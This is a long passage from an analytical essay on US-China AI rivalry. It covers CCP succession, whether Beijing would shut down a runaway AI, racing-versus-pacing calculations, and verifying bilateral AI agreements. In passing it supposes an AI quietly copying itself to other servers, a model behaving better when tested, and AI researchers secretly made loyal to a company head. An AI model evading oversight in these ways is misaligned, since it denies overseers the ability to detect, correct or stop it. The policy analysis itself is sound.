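China has no comparable procedure. Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies the party's leaders, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in May 2025 that there was no plan for who would follow Xi. Naming an heir has gone badly in the past because the heir becomes a target. Many members of the Politburo have little history of working together, which Shih thinks is probably deliberate, since colleagues who trusted one another might unite against Xi. He expects the next transition to be more brutal than the one after Mao's death in 1976. If AGI arrived during it, the winning faction would gain control of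 the AI. An American handover at such a moment would also be dangerous, but everyone would know its date and rules in advance.

### Moral change and the sharing of wealth

The Effective Altruism Forum writer considered the effect on trillions of future people. On that scale, the writer argued, the persecution of minorities today would count for little, terrible as it is. A party that could no longer lose power might even relax its censorship, though the writer conceded that entrenched regimes rarely have. The writer saw the loss of moral progress as the greater harm. Recent centuries extended moral concern to peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals, and the writer thought free argument was more likely to continue this than a few permanent rulers were. The best evidence offered was Taiwan, which shares much of the mainland's cultural heritage but became far more liberal under democratic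 institutions. The writer therefore blamed the system of government rather than Chinese values.

A reader objected that China's leaders have changed their worldview several times in a century, so their current values may be a poor guide to the distant future. But the largest change came after Mao died, and a leadership that used AI to make its rule permanent could prevent the next one.

Some participants expected the party to share AI's wealth more fairly. In the LessWrong thread, sammyboiz argued that 50 years of American productivity growth had enriched the very wealthy while workers' wages stagnated, and that China keeps its capitalists under control. Wagner replied that Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism". Shih's description of government spending supports Wagner. He told Patel that some teachers and civil servants go unpaid for four or five months of the year while the government spends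 heavily on defence and technology, and that many migrant workers barely get by. The party's budget is better evidence of how it would use new wealth than its communist name, but the American record sammyboiz described is no more encouraging.

### War and intervention abroad

America's foreign policy record looks worse than China's. A contributor to another LessWrong discussion, *About the US vs. China argument*, wrote that China seems less interventionist and that the United States is more willing to go to war, but asked whether this was only because the United States is stronger. A government's record of leaving others alone doesn't show whether it lacks the desire to dominate them or the power to do so.

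Shih and Patel had this problem when they discussed Taiwan, because both of their explanations for why Xi has not attacked fit the facts so far. Shih argued that if Xi wanted the island whatever the consequences, he would already have attacked during his 12 years in power. Patel suggested that Xi might be waiting until China could feed and power itself through a war.

There is at least one test of how the United States behaves with an overwhelming advantage. Purplehermann, another participant in Tomás B.'s thread, noted that it mostly let other countries go their own way even when its nuclear weapons gave it extreme military dominance. The example is useful, but the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, as Drexel (2026) points out in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, and the officials of the 1940s are long gone. The People's Republic has never been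 the world's strongest power, so there is no comparable test for it.

A commenter called Ben argued the opposite on ideological grounds. He said Americans tend to think democracy is good for everyone, whereas a Chinese AI might hold that Confucian thought suits the Chinese and that foreigners may keep philosophies it considers worse, as long as they do China no harm. Ben prefers American ideals, but he fears that a government that believes its values are universal is more likely to impose them on the whole world. His Chinese AI is hypothetical, though, and he offered no evidence that Chinese officials think this way.

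### Would the party pull the plug?

The June 2026 essay makes the most original argument for a Chinese lead, because it turns the party's worst trait into a reason for trust. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI that escaped human control would threaten the power of whoever governs.
2. The CCP puts keeping power above almost everything else, so it would treat such an AI as an enemy.
3. It is already preparing the means to stop one.
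4. It can give orders to AI companies, and has accepted slower progress in AI for the sake of other goals.
5. Washington is reluctant to interfere with private companies, and may act only after a public outcry.

If an AI that nobody controls is more dangerous than an obedient one in the wrong hands, a Chinese lead might be safer. MattJ similarly argued in the 2025 thread that autocrats would be more cautious because they fear any rival.

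The evidence for the third step comes from Shih. He told Patel that Ding Xuexiang, the member of the party's top committee who oversees technology, gave a speech at Davos saying, in Shih's paraphrase, that China must invest in AI but can't go all out without knowing what the brakes are. Shih expects the party to place people in government agencies and companies who can stop an AI system. He is "all but certain" that someone at DeepSeek's headquarters can already shut its system down, because every major Chinese internet company has a team with that power. This is a well-informed inference, but he did not claim to know of such a team at DeepSeek.

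To support the fourth step, the author cites Beijing's refusal of Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington lifted its ban on selling them, and its publicising of court rulings that protect workers whom AI might replace. Both decisions probably slow Chinese AI. But a government that expected AGI to be decades away, and wanted its own chip industry and no unrest in the meantime, would make the same choices, as the author concedes about the chips. The contrast with American companies has also weakened since June. The author thought they had never slowed down and had only looked for ways to go faster, but three months later Amodei was calling for a slower pace.

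The third step is the weakest, because the power to stop an AI only helps if officials use it for the right reason. When Patel asked what would make the party stop an AI, Shih's example was a flood of content about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, spreading faster than censors could remove it. The South China Morning Post's *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* mentions a chatbot that a Chinese platform withdrew after it described the Chinese dream as living in America. Both examples concern embarrassment or subversion. An AI that was quietly copying itself to other servers might never produce anything critical of the party, and an official trained to look for dissent could easily miss it. Even so, people with the authority to shut a system down would be useful if someone else noticed the danger.

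The essay's author also raised the problem that officials under authoritarian rule are afraid to report bad news. An inspector who found a fault might ignore it or patch it over, since stopping the project would mark him as a troublemaker. Someone who warned the public would probably be punished, so every warning would have to go up through the party. Shih's account of the pandemic suggests that warnings sometimes reach the top but are overruled. He said that China's leaders knew from their experts that the American mRNA vaccines were better, but sold only Chinese vaccines to protect state-owned drug companies. He thinks they nearly always put protecting the party and its main instruments ahead of technical advice. That priority would help if the leaders saw the AI as a threat to the party, but do harm if they saw it as one of the party's instruments.

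China's leaders might well see superintelligence as a way to keep power. GeneSmith answered MattJ that if the party came to believe this, it would make building superintelligence its top priority. Shih himself says that Xi cares about technology mainly because he wants to win the competition with the United States. When DeepSeek became famous, Xi met its founder, and the big technology companies adopted its model as fast as they could. The South China Morning Post piece argued that because Beijing's rivals are already trying to win, Beijing has to try too and accept that the result might escape its control.

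Even if the whole argument succeeded, it would not show that a Chinese lead is preferable. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if America leads and 5 per cent if China does. A Chinese lead is then better only if a Chinese-led future without catastrophe is worth at least 84 per cent as much as an American-led one (0.80 divided by 0.95). The motive that makes the party likely to stop a rebellious AI would also make it likely to use an obedient one to rule forever, so anyone who finds the second step convincing has reason to think a Chinese-led future would be worth much less than an American-led one, even without catastrophe.

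### How large the gap would have to be

Most people in the dispute ask which future would be better. To choose a strategy, they also need to know how much better, because racing to secure the better future may increase the chance that neither happens.

A small calculation shows this. All its figures are invented. Let an American-led future be worth 1, a Chinese-led future v, and a catastrophe, such as the loss of human control over AI, 0. The United States can pace its development, which means slowing down for safety, or race. Pacing brings a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and, if there is none, a 60 per cent chance of American leadership. Racing raises these to 20 and 80 per cent. The expected values are:

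- pacing: 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.4v) = 0.54 + 0.36v
- racing: 0.8 × (0.8 + 0.2v) = 0.64 + 0.16v

Racing comes out ahead only if v is below 0.5.

| Value of a Chinese-led future (v) | Pacing | Racing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as good as an American-led one) | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 0 (as bad as catastrophe) | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| −1 (far worse than catastrophe) | 0.18 | 0.48 |

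On these figures, someone who thinks Chinese leadership would destroy 40 per cent of the future's value should still prefer pacing, while someone who expects a permanent global tyranny should prefer racing. They could agree on every fact about Beijing's record and differ only on what it would mean for the rest of the world.

The threshold of 0.5 depends heavily on the other inputs, however, so it is not a finding. If racing raised the chance of catastrophe only to 12 per cent, it would be the better choice whenever v was below about 0.89. The effect of pacing on American leadership matters just as much. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, contends that safety measures affect the race so little that "even the sign is uncertain". If pacing reduced the chance of American leadership from 80 per cent to 78, rather than to 60, racing would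 be better only if v were below about −1.6, so even people who thought a Chinese-led future somewhat worse than extinction should favour pacing. Anyone who accepts the blog's claim can therefore choose pacing without resolving most of the dispute about the two governments.

The calculation also treats leadership as all or nothing. Grunewald wrote that the choice is rarely between AGI in America and AGI in China, and more often between an American lead over China of 6 to 12 months and one of 3 to 6 months. Drexel, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, doubts that either country will gain a lead large and lasting enough to spread its values unchallenged. He adds that leading in a technology doesn't determine whose values it serves. American engineers built the internet to resist central control, but China used it for surveillance and censorship. If he is right, the two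 futures differ less than they seem to, and v moves closer to 1.

The calculation also leaves out China's reactions, although an American sprint might provoke a Chinese one or even a war. It assumes the same risk of catastrophe whichever country leads, and the June essay disputes that assumption. The Effective Altruism Forum writer disputes it in the opposite direction, arguing that because the United States is ahead now, a Chinese lead would probably be narrow, with both countries too hurried to do careful safety work.

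The numbers also depend on whose good they measure. A Uyghur, a Taiwanese voter and a farmer in Kenya could reasonably give v different values. The June essay's author would on balance prefer an American victory because the author lives in a country allied with the United States. The essay also cites a Gallup poll in which more people worldwide disapproved than approved of each power.

### Evidence of conduct and guesses about culture

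Some inputs to v come from what governments have done, such as China's censorship, its camps in Xinjiang and its lack of a succession plan. Others are guesses about what Chinese people are like. One commenter in the 2025 thread called Chinese culture "less sympathetic in general", and another disputed the claim. The Effective Altruism Forum writer mentioned that China came last of 24 countries in charitable giving, but put little weight on it. A reader who had tried to persuade Chinese acquaintances to donate said they usually answered that such help was the local government's job. Even a sound measure of private generosity would be weak evidence of how the Politburo would use superintelligence.

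Writers can also easily slip into comparing one country's people with the other's rulers. In a comment on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, JenniferRM praised Americans for donating to charity and for creating Wikipedia and giving it away, and condemned the CCP for blocking Wikipedia and for its "gulags". Another commenter, Afterimage, noticed that this compared the American people with China's leaders. JenniferRM replied that the American public and its legal traditions restrain its leaders, whereas nobody elected China's. This is a fair defence, provided that those restraints still work when a government has superintelligence. A like-for-like comparison would pair the White House with the Politburo, or Wikipedia's volunteers with the many Chinese people who, by JenniferRM's account, break the law to read it.

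In *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture*, Ben Millwood worried that Aschenbrenner's fear of a global dystopia imposed by China came from "crudely analogising the CCP to the USSR", or from projecting American expansionism onto Beijing, rather than from evidence. He had the impression that China's leaders care about national security and about territory they regard as Chinese, and have little interest in dominating the world unless others threaten them. If so, they might be more open to the argument that AGI is too dangerous to build.

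Millwood admitted that he is no expert on China and that he had read only summaries of Aschenbrenner when he wrote. His criticism is partly unfair, because Aschenbrenner does cite Chinese conduct and doesn't claim to know the party's intentions. But the habit he criticised is real. When the June essay's author wanted an example of officials hiding a fault, he thought first of Chernobyl, and GeneSmith's evidence that the party would take risks in a race was the Soviet biological weapons programme. The two states share a Leninist design, so the comparison has some value, but Shih's account of the vaccine decision is about China's own government. It also points to a different failure, because its leaders hear the truth and put the party first, while the leaders in the Soviet story don't hear it.

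One reply to Millwood quoted a report in which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, judged an AI catastrophe more likely to start in China. The think tank cited the Chinese government's mismanagement of crises and its censorship of news about accidents, which are matters of conduct. It also cited a 2022 survey in which the Chinese public was the most optimistic in the world about AI, but citizens' optimism doesn't show that their government will be careless. It added that countries slightly behind in a technology race tend to take the greatest risks to catch up. If that is true, the risk comes from a country's position in the race, and the same would apply to the United States if China pulled ahead.

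The June essay assumes that Chinese officials would be too frightened to report a dangerous AI, then asks whether that assumption is jingoistic. It looks for evidence and finds a number of cases in which the state punished people for speaking out about real problems, so it keeps the assumption, now with better support. Millwood thinks all undemocratic governments are illegitimate and the Chinese government is inhumane, but he still wants people to find out what it is trying to do.

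### The risk that any government entrenches itself

Valuing an American-led future at 1 tacitly assumes that the United States would remain a democracy. The commenter sanyer argued that it might not, because whichever group controlled a superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country, including the courts and legislature meant to restrain it. Another commenter, mako yass, thought this would require an implausible conspiracy, in which many capable researchers agreed to do something plainly illegal and dangerous and none of them talked. In reply, sanyer said the researchers might themselves be AI systems, which a company's head could order to make their successors secretly loyal to him. Amodei's fear about drone armies is the same worry applied to the military.

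Thane Ruthenis thought the danger had grown with the current administration. He thought earlier ones might have kept up democratic habits out of inertia even if they had superintelligence, but that this one is much more willing to test the limits of what it may do. The June essay made the kind of forecast about Washington that others make about Beijing. The United States has sanctioned officials of the International Criminal Court, and the essay raised the possibility that AI could automatically extend such penalties to anyone whose activism or opinions Washington disliked. The essay also listed ways in which it claimed Washington already misuses AI, including hacking foreign governments and helping to fight what it considered illegal wars.

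Both governments have committed abuses, but their records are not equal. Americans can sue their government, publish its secrets and vote it out, while Chinese citizens currently can't do any of these safely. This difference in institutions is the best reason for setting v below 1, but it applies only while that difference lasts. If the United States raced by handing its most powerful AI to a few officials working in secret, an American victory would be worth less than the value of 1 used in the calculation.

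## Making AI agreements with a government one distrusts

Washington and Beijing could also agree on ways to make an AI catastrophe less likely, whichever of them leads in AI. They began to try in 2026. Trump made a state visit to China from 13 to 15 May, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), and the following week the South China Morning Post (2026) reported that Beijing had confirmed plans for a formal dialogue on AI. Neither government trusts the other, so anyone who supports such talks has to explain why a promise from the other side is worth having.

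### The September summit

Bessent and a Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, lead the dialogue, which grew out of their trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* cites China's Ministry of Commerce as saying that the two sides have already held a first session. Xi's state visit to Washington immediately followed the trade talks and ended on 25 September.

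Late that night the White House said the two countries had set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Another exchange was due by November, and the countries would also open a channel for "SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for all AI. He dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes intelligence sound fake.

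Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports the same two commitments in nearly the same words, but calls the technology "artificial intelligence" throughout. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term. According to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), China's foreign ministry said it respected Trump's change of term and "attaches importance" to it, which falls short of agreeing to use it. The name matters little, but within a day of the summit the two governments were describing its results differently.

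Washington and Beijing also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Beijing wants the United Nations to take the central role. When a foreign reporter asked whether the new mechanism was closer to American thinking, the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, repeated that position and said China was also willing to talk to the United States directly (Lianhe Zaobao, *AI合作机制偏美方思路？*). A channel for reporting accidents has the advantage that both sides can use it without giving up their views on global governance.

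The fact sheet does not define "incident". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it was unclear what each government would have to tell the other. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, asked several specialists what the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan thought the two sides would concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, and said that anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

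Triolo also noted that each government would first need a domestic rule requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents. Without one, a government could keep its promise to Beijing or Washington in good faith and still pass on nothing, because its companies had not told it about any incidents.

### Bessent's account of November

Bessent described the plans in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations shortly before the next summit. He expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences.

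Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes three versions from the same interview. In the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the second, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". In the third, no major military operation should be launched without human involvement.

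These are different rules. Suppose a general orders an attack and a swarm of drones then picks its own targets. The attack satisfies the third version, because a human launched it, but breaks the first. Whether it breaks the second depends on whether choosing targets counts as a major action. Armies are most likely to want autonomy in this kind of case, because a drone that has lost its radio link can't receive human approval.

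Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) doesn't mention military AI. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should jointly guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI "always" under human control, which is close to what he had said at the White House in September. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". But according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the understanding on military AI appeared in no written statement after the talks. In November 2024, by contrast, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment was narrower, but both governments included it in their written accounts, so each could quote it to the other.

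The November round produced a spoken understanding that only one side has described, and its accounts have varied. The understanding may still be useful, because officials often settle principles before details and Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, had thought that even September's modest results might be close to the most the two countries could achieve together.

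AI-based attacks have involved American models, contrary to Bessent's remark that any such attack "comes from these, the Chinese models". The hackers whom Anthropic caught in 2025 were using Claude, and the agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on OpenAI's models. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If the incident channel had existed that summer, the US government might well have been the first with something to report.

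### What past conduct predicts

Political scientists have long debated whether leaders judge a rival by its record. Most of their work is about threats, and whether a government that backed down last time will back down again.

Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), argued that leaders in a crisis pay little attention to a rival's past record. Instead, they ask whether the rival now has the power to carry out its threat and enough at stake to make that worthwhile. He tested this against records of discussions among leaders and their advisers during the crises before the Second World War, the Berlin crises of 1958 to 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis. His best evidence comes from Berlin, where Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines for the Western powers to give way over the city and repeatedly let them pass. If his record had mattered most, American and British officials should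 have taken him less seriously each time, but Press found that they took him more seriously, because Soviet nuclear strength was growing.

Jonathan Mercer argued in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) that leaders draw conclusions about one another's character, but selectively. People tend to attribute an unwelcome act to the character of whoever did it, and a welcome one to circumstances. A rival that stands firm therefore seems aggressive by nature, while a rival that gives way seems to have had no choice. With allies, standing firm is the welcome act, so a loyal ally gets little credit and a disloyal one gets a bad reputation. Mercer examined how statesmen explained one another's behaviour in three crises before the First World War, over Morocco in 1905 and 1911 and over Bosnia in 1908, and found that their explanations mostly fitted this pattern.

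Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo challenged both books in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015). They pointed out that a reputation may deter others from starting a crisis, an effect that scholars who study only crises will miss. They therefore used statistics on military disputes between states to see which countries were challenged in the first place. After allowing for differences in power and other likely causes, they found that countries that had backed down in earlier disputes were more likely to face new challenges. Some unmeasured weakness could still have caused both the retreat and the later challenge, but the result is good evidence that past behaviour matters.

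All three studies concern resolve, whereas an AI agreement depends on whether a government will keep a promise to hold back. Michael Tomz's *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), a history of government debt over three centuries, is closer to that question. Tomz found that lenders charged more to governments with poor repayment records, and also considered whether a government had defaulted in good times or bad. A record of broken promises is therefore relevant, as long as one also considers what made breaking them attractive.

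Press's questions about power and interest help in judging whether Beijing would comply. It would gain little from hiding an AI accident that might spread back into China, but a good deal from hiding a military advantage. It also has the power to make companies comply. In Lindsay's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a US-based technology analyst, says that Chinese regulators have checked more than 700 models before release. He calls the belief that China would never slow down "complete BS". The checks cover political messages as well as safety, so they are better evidence that Beijing can make laboratories wait than that it can spot a dangerous model.

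Mercer's theory suggests that neither government could earn any trust by complying with an AI agreement if both explained away good behaviour. If Beijing kept the agreement, suspicious Americans could say that it lacked the chips to do otherwise, and if Beijing broke it, they would say that this is what the party is like. Chinese officials could explain American behaviour in the same way. One remedy is for each side to write down beforehand what it would expect to see if the other were complying, so that both have to count that evidence if it appears.

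### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

The closest precedent between these two governments is a promise that Barack Obama and Xi made in September 2015. They agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies' commercial advantage. The two sides also set up a regular dialogue and a hotline. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage. It would not have forbidden the theft of government files on more than 21 million people, which American officials had disclosed that summer, because the files had no commercial use.

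The best-known measurement is in *Red Line Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye, which tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests and counted the networks they had broken into. The monthly number fell from more than 60 in early 2013 to fewer than ten by May 2016, but most of the decline came before the pledge. FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014 and suggested several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the army, his campaign against corruption, and growing pressure from the United States, which had indicted five Chinese officers for hacking in May 2014. The United States government was also preparing sanctions on Chinese companies in the weeks before the summit.

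Other evidence suggested from the start that China was not keeping the agreement. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported in October 2015 that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies since the agreement, beginning the day after it was made. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China was by then well outside the agreement, though he acknowledged that attacks had dropped sharply after it. A month later American prosecutors charged two men with stealing business secrets for China's Ministry of State Security in a campaign that had continued while the agreement was in place. Beijing denied the accusations.

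The dispute is partly about what the figures mean, because FireEye could count only the intrusions that it or its customers found. If hacking moved from clumsy army units to the more careful hackers of the Ministry of State Security, the number would fall even if the amount stolen did not. The rest of the dispute is about the agreement's wording. A stolen jet engine design helps both China's air force and its aircraft makers, and an outsider can rarely prove which of them the thief meant to help.

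Beijing most likely cut back for a few years, when hacking was doing it more harm than good, and resumed as relations worsened. That record should disappoint anyone who hoped the promise alone would restrain Beijing, but it fits Press's view fairly well, since behaviour followed the incentives. The pledge did help in one respect, because it gave the United States an agreed standard that it could accuse China of breaking, where before it could only complain.

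### The Soviet biological weapons programme

A much worse breach occurred under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned developing and stockpiling germs as weapons but provided for no inspections. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme. By 1974 it had set up Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines while its scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Tens of thousands of people eventually took part in the wider programme. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the plant but could not prove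 it. Fifteen years later, in 1994, Matthew Meselson and colleagues published a map showing that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

Western governments learned the Soviet programme's true size from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, who defected to Britain in 1989, when the treaty was 17 years old. In the LessWrong discussion of a Chinese-led future, GeneSmith cited the programme to show that a communist party will take great risks in a race. The programme is better evidence about treaties, because the same Soviet leadership behaved quite differently under a treaty that had inspectors.

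In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan agreed to scrap all their intermediate-range land-based missiles. American inspectors watched the destruction and kept a permanent post at the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. During those same years, the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons through Biopreparat, in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. The comparison is imperfect, since missiles are much easier to count than flasks, and Gorbachev inherited the weapons laboratories from his predecessors. But anyone who judged Soviet honesty in general would have been wrong about one of the two treaties.

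The Soviets also distrusted the Americans. Richard Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues assumed this was a lie and thought they were keeping up with a secret American effort. In December 1991 he toured the former American sites with a Soviet delegation, found no weapons work, and concluded that the programme really had ended. A true American promise had failed to reassure the Soviets for 22 years because they had no way to check it. Even honest governments therefore need verification if they want others to believe them.

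### What inspectors could check in AI

Verification means checking whether a party is doing what it promised. It lets a government ask what it would see if the other side cheated, and whether it would see it in time, instead of asking whether the other side can be trusted. Paul Nitze, who advised Reagan on arms control, argued that verification has to expose any violation large enough to matter, early enough for the other side to respond, but need not expose every violation.

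Hardware is the most promising thing to monitor in an AI agreement. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity, usually in buildings that satellites can photograph. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit describes how inspectors might also check what the chips are used for. Each chip would occasionally save a small record of the model it was training. The owner would log every large training run, and inspectors would check the records from a sample of chips against that log. They would also need to track chips from the factory, so that nobody could keep an undeclared stock. Parts of this scheme still need engineering work, and it would not cover chips that were already unaccounted for.

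Other promises would be harder to check.

| Possible promise | What the other side could observe | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| To limit the computing power used in training | Large data centres, their electricity use, chip sales and, with access, training logs | Undeclared chips, training split among many small sites, and better algorithms that need less computing |
| To test models before release | The results and, with access, a repeat of the tests | A stronger model kept for internal use, or one that behaves better when it is being tested |
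| To report serious incidents | Incidents that do damage in the other country | Accidents that stay inside a laboratory or an army |
| To keep a human involved in military decisions | Published doctrine, exercises and some weapon designs | Whether the human has time to refuse, and whether a software update has removed that step |

The September channel and the November understanding both belong in the lower half of this table. The channel is still useful for preventing misunderstandings during an incident. A government that has lost control of an AI agent has its own reasons to tell the country whose hospitals the agent is attacking, even if nobody checks. The November understanding, a military promise, lacks this kind of incentive, because a commander who expects the enemy to let its machines decide faster has a reason to do the same and hide it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington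 think tank, told VOA that China's army already wants AI to speed up its decisions, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's advice unless someone defines which decisions humans must make.

Software is the hardest part to monitor. Someone can copy a finished model onto a few drives, and satellites can't detect a new idea for training one. Hardware can also go unnoticed. Graylin told Lindsay about a Chinese food delivery company that released a near-frontier model "with no notice", trained on 50,000 Huawei chips. A cluster that size is large enough to find, but someone has to think to check that kind of company.

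Verification also poses a risk to both governments, because an inspector who sees enough of a training run to confirm its size may learn how to repeat it. Triolo similarly thinks the incident channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A rival can learn from an honest accident report which systems a country has and how they fail.

### American conduct as seen from Beijing

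Export controls are among the main American acts that make Chinese officials and scholars wary. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department again restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent remotely. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Zhu Feng, a professor of international relations at Nanjing University, called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year, but said it would not change America's basic choice to compete strategically with China.

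In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing said that Washington needed to deal with "the negative factors it has introduced". Wu Xinbo of Fudan University stressed Taiwan in the same article, saying it bears directly on stability between the two countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted that Beijing sees parts of American policy in the Indo-Pacific as containment. Containment has a much better reputation in Washington, where people associate it with Kennan and the peaceful end of the Cold War.

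The list also includes American hacking. Documents that Edward Snowden took from the National Security Agency showed that it had broken into Huawei's servers, and Chinese officials have cited his disclosures ever since when Americans complain about Chinese spying. The US government answers that it doesn't steal secrets to benefit American companies. That difference is real, and the two governments recognized it in their 2015 pledge, but it does little to reassure Huawei.

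Beijing also has reasons to doubt American promises. The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. In 2001 it rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. American officials argued that the inspections would expose commercial and defensive secrets without catching cheats. China's foreign ministry still accuses Washington of being alone in blocking verification of the convention. The American objection may have been sound, but Americans would be suspicious if Beijing gave the same reason for keeping inspectors out of its data centres.

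Beijing's complaints about Washington pass most of the tests that apply to American complaints about China. They concern a government, they cite things it has done, and Washington could answer them by acting differently. They do less well on consistency. Beijing objects to chip controls as an abuse of trade while using rare earth licences in much the same way, and its censors would never let a Chinese Snowden publish.

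Because of elections, Chinese officials have to consider whether the next American president will keep this one's word, a problem Beijing doesn't pose for Washington. NDTV reports that in Shenzhen, Trump assured Xi there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge, but Trump has two years left in office. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped draft the new chip rules, sat beside him at that meeting, so even Trump's own friendliness was not a reliable sign of what his government would do.

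### How Chinese readers receive American writing on AI safety

Chinese suspicion of Washington doesn't extend to everything Americans write about AI. In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, collected 61 mainland Chinese pieces about four American works, including Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*. Duff found that 85 per cent of the pieces reported on the works neutrally. One of China's most popular AI channels called Amodei "gentle and elegant", although he is among the best-known supporters of chip controls against China.

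Many readers did not learn that from the coverage. Only 43 per cent of the pieces mentioned competition between the United States and China, and only 18 per cent of those about Amodei's essay did. A financial news service published a nearly complete translation of the essay but left out the paragraph that names the CCP as a threat. A recruitment firm's translation turned "CCP" into "large state entities". Duff thinks editors probably made these changes themselves, partly from caution and partly because their readers care more about technology than geopolitics. The original essays are freely available in China.

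The findings are encouraging for talks about accidents, because Chinese specialists are likely to arrive knowing the arguments about loss of control. They are weaker evidence about officials, because neutral coverage doesn't show agreement and state-affiliated outlets and institutes produced very little of it. Because of the cuts, some Chinese readers also know Amodei as someone worried about dangerous machines, while the officials negotiating with Bessent have presumably read the paragraph about the CCP.

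### Precautions that look like hostility

Each government can explain its own measures as defensive. Bessent told CNBC that the best protection against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. The American government restricts China's access to chips and says it "must stay ahead", and its president has declared that "whoever wins SI wins". To a Chinese planner, the United States seems to be preparing to dominate China. He would advise Beijing to build its own chips, keep its hold on critical minerals and stop its best engineers from travelling. Americans would then cite all three as evidence that China is preparing for a conflict.

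Military measures can also create distrust. On 30 September, five days after Xi left Washington, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American use of AI and drones. The command may be a sensible response to what China's army is doing, and it may keep humans in charge of every important decision, but Beijing can't tell that from the name. If the Chinese army had announced such a command that week, many Americans would have concluded that Xi's words about human control were a trick.

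Robert Jervis, whose *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) is the standard account of the subject, argued that the dilemma eases when others can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Guarding a laboratory against theft, testing a model before release and requiring companies to report accidents are easy to recognize as defensive, because they protect a country without weakening its rival. Chip controls can't look harmless to China, because they work by holding it back. A government may still decide that they are worth the resentment, but it should expect Beijing to treat them as hostile and shouldn't count that reaction as further proof of bad intentions.

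## Claims about Chinese character and civilisation in talk of the AI race

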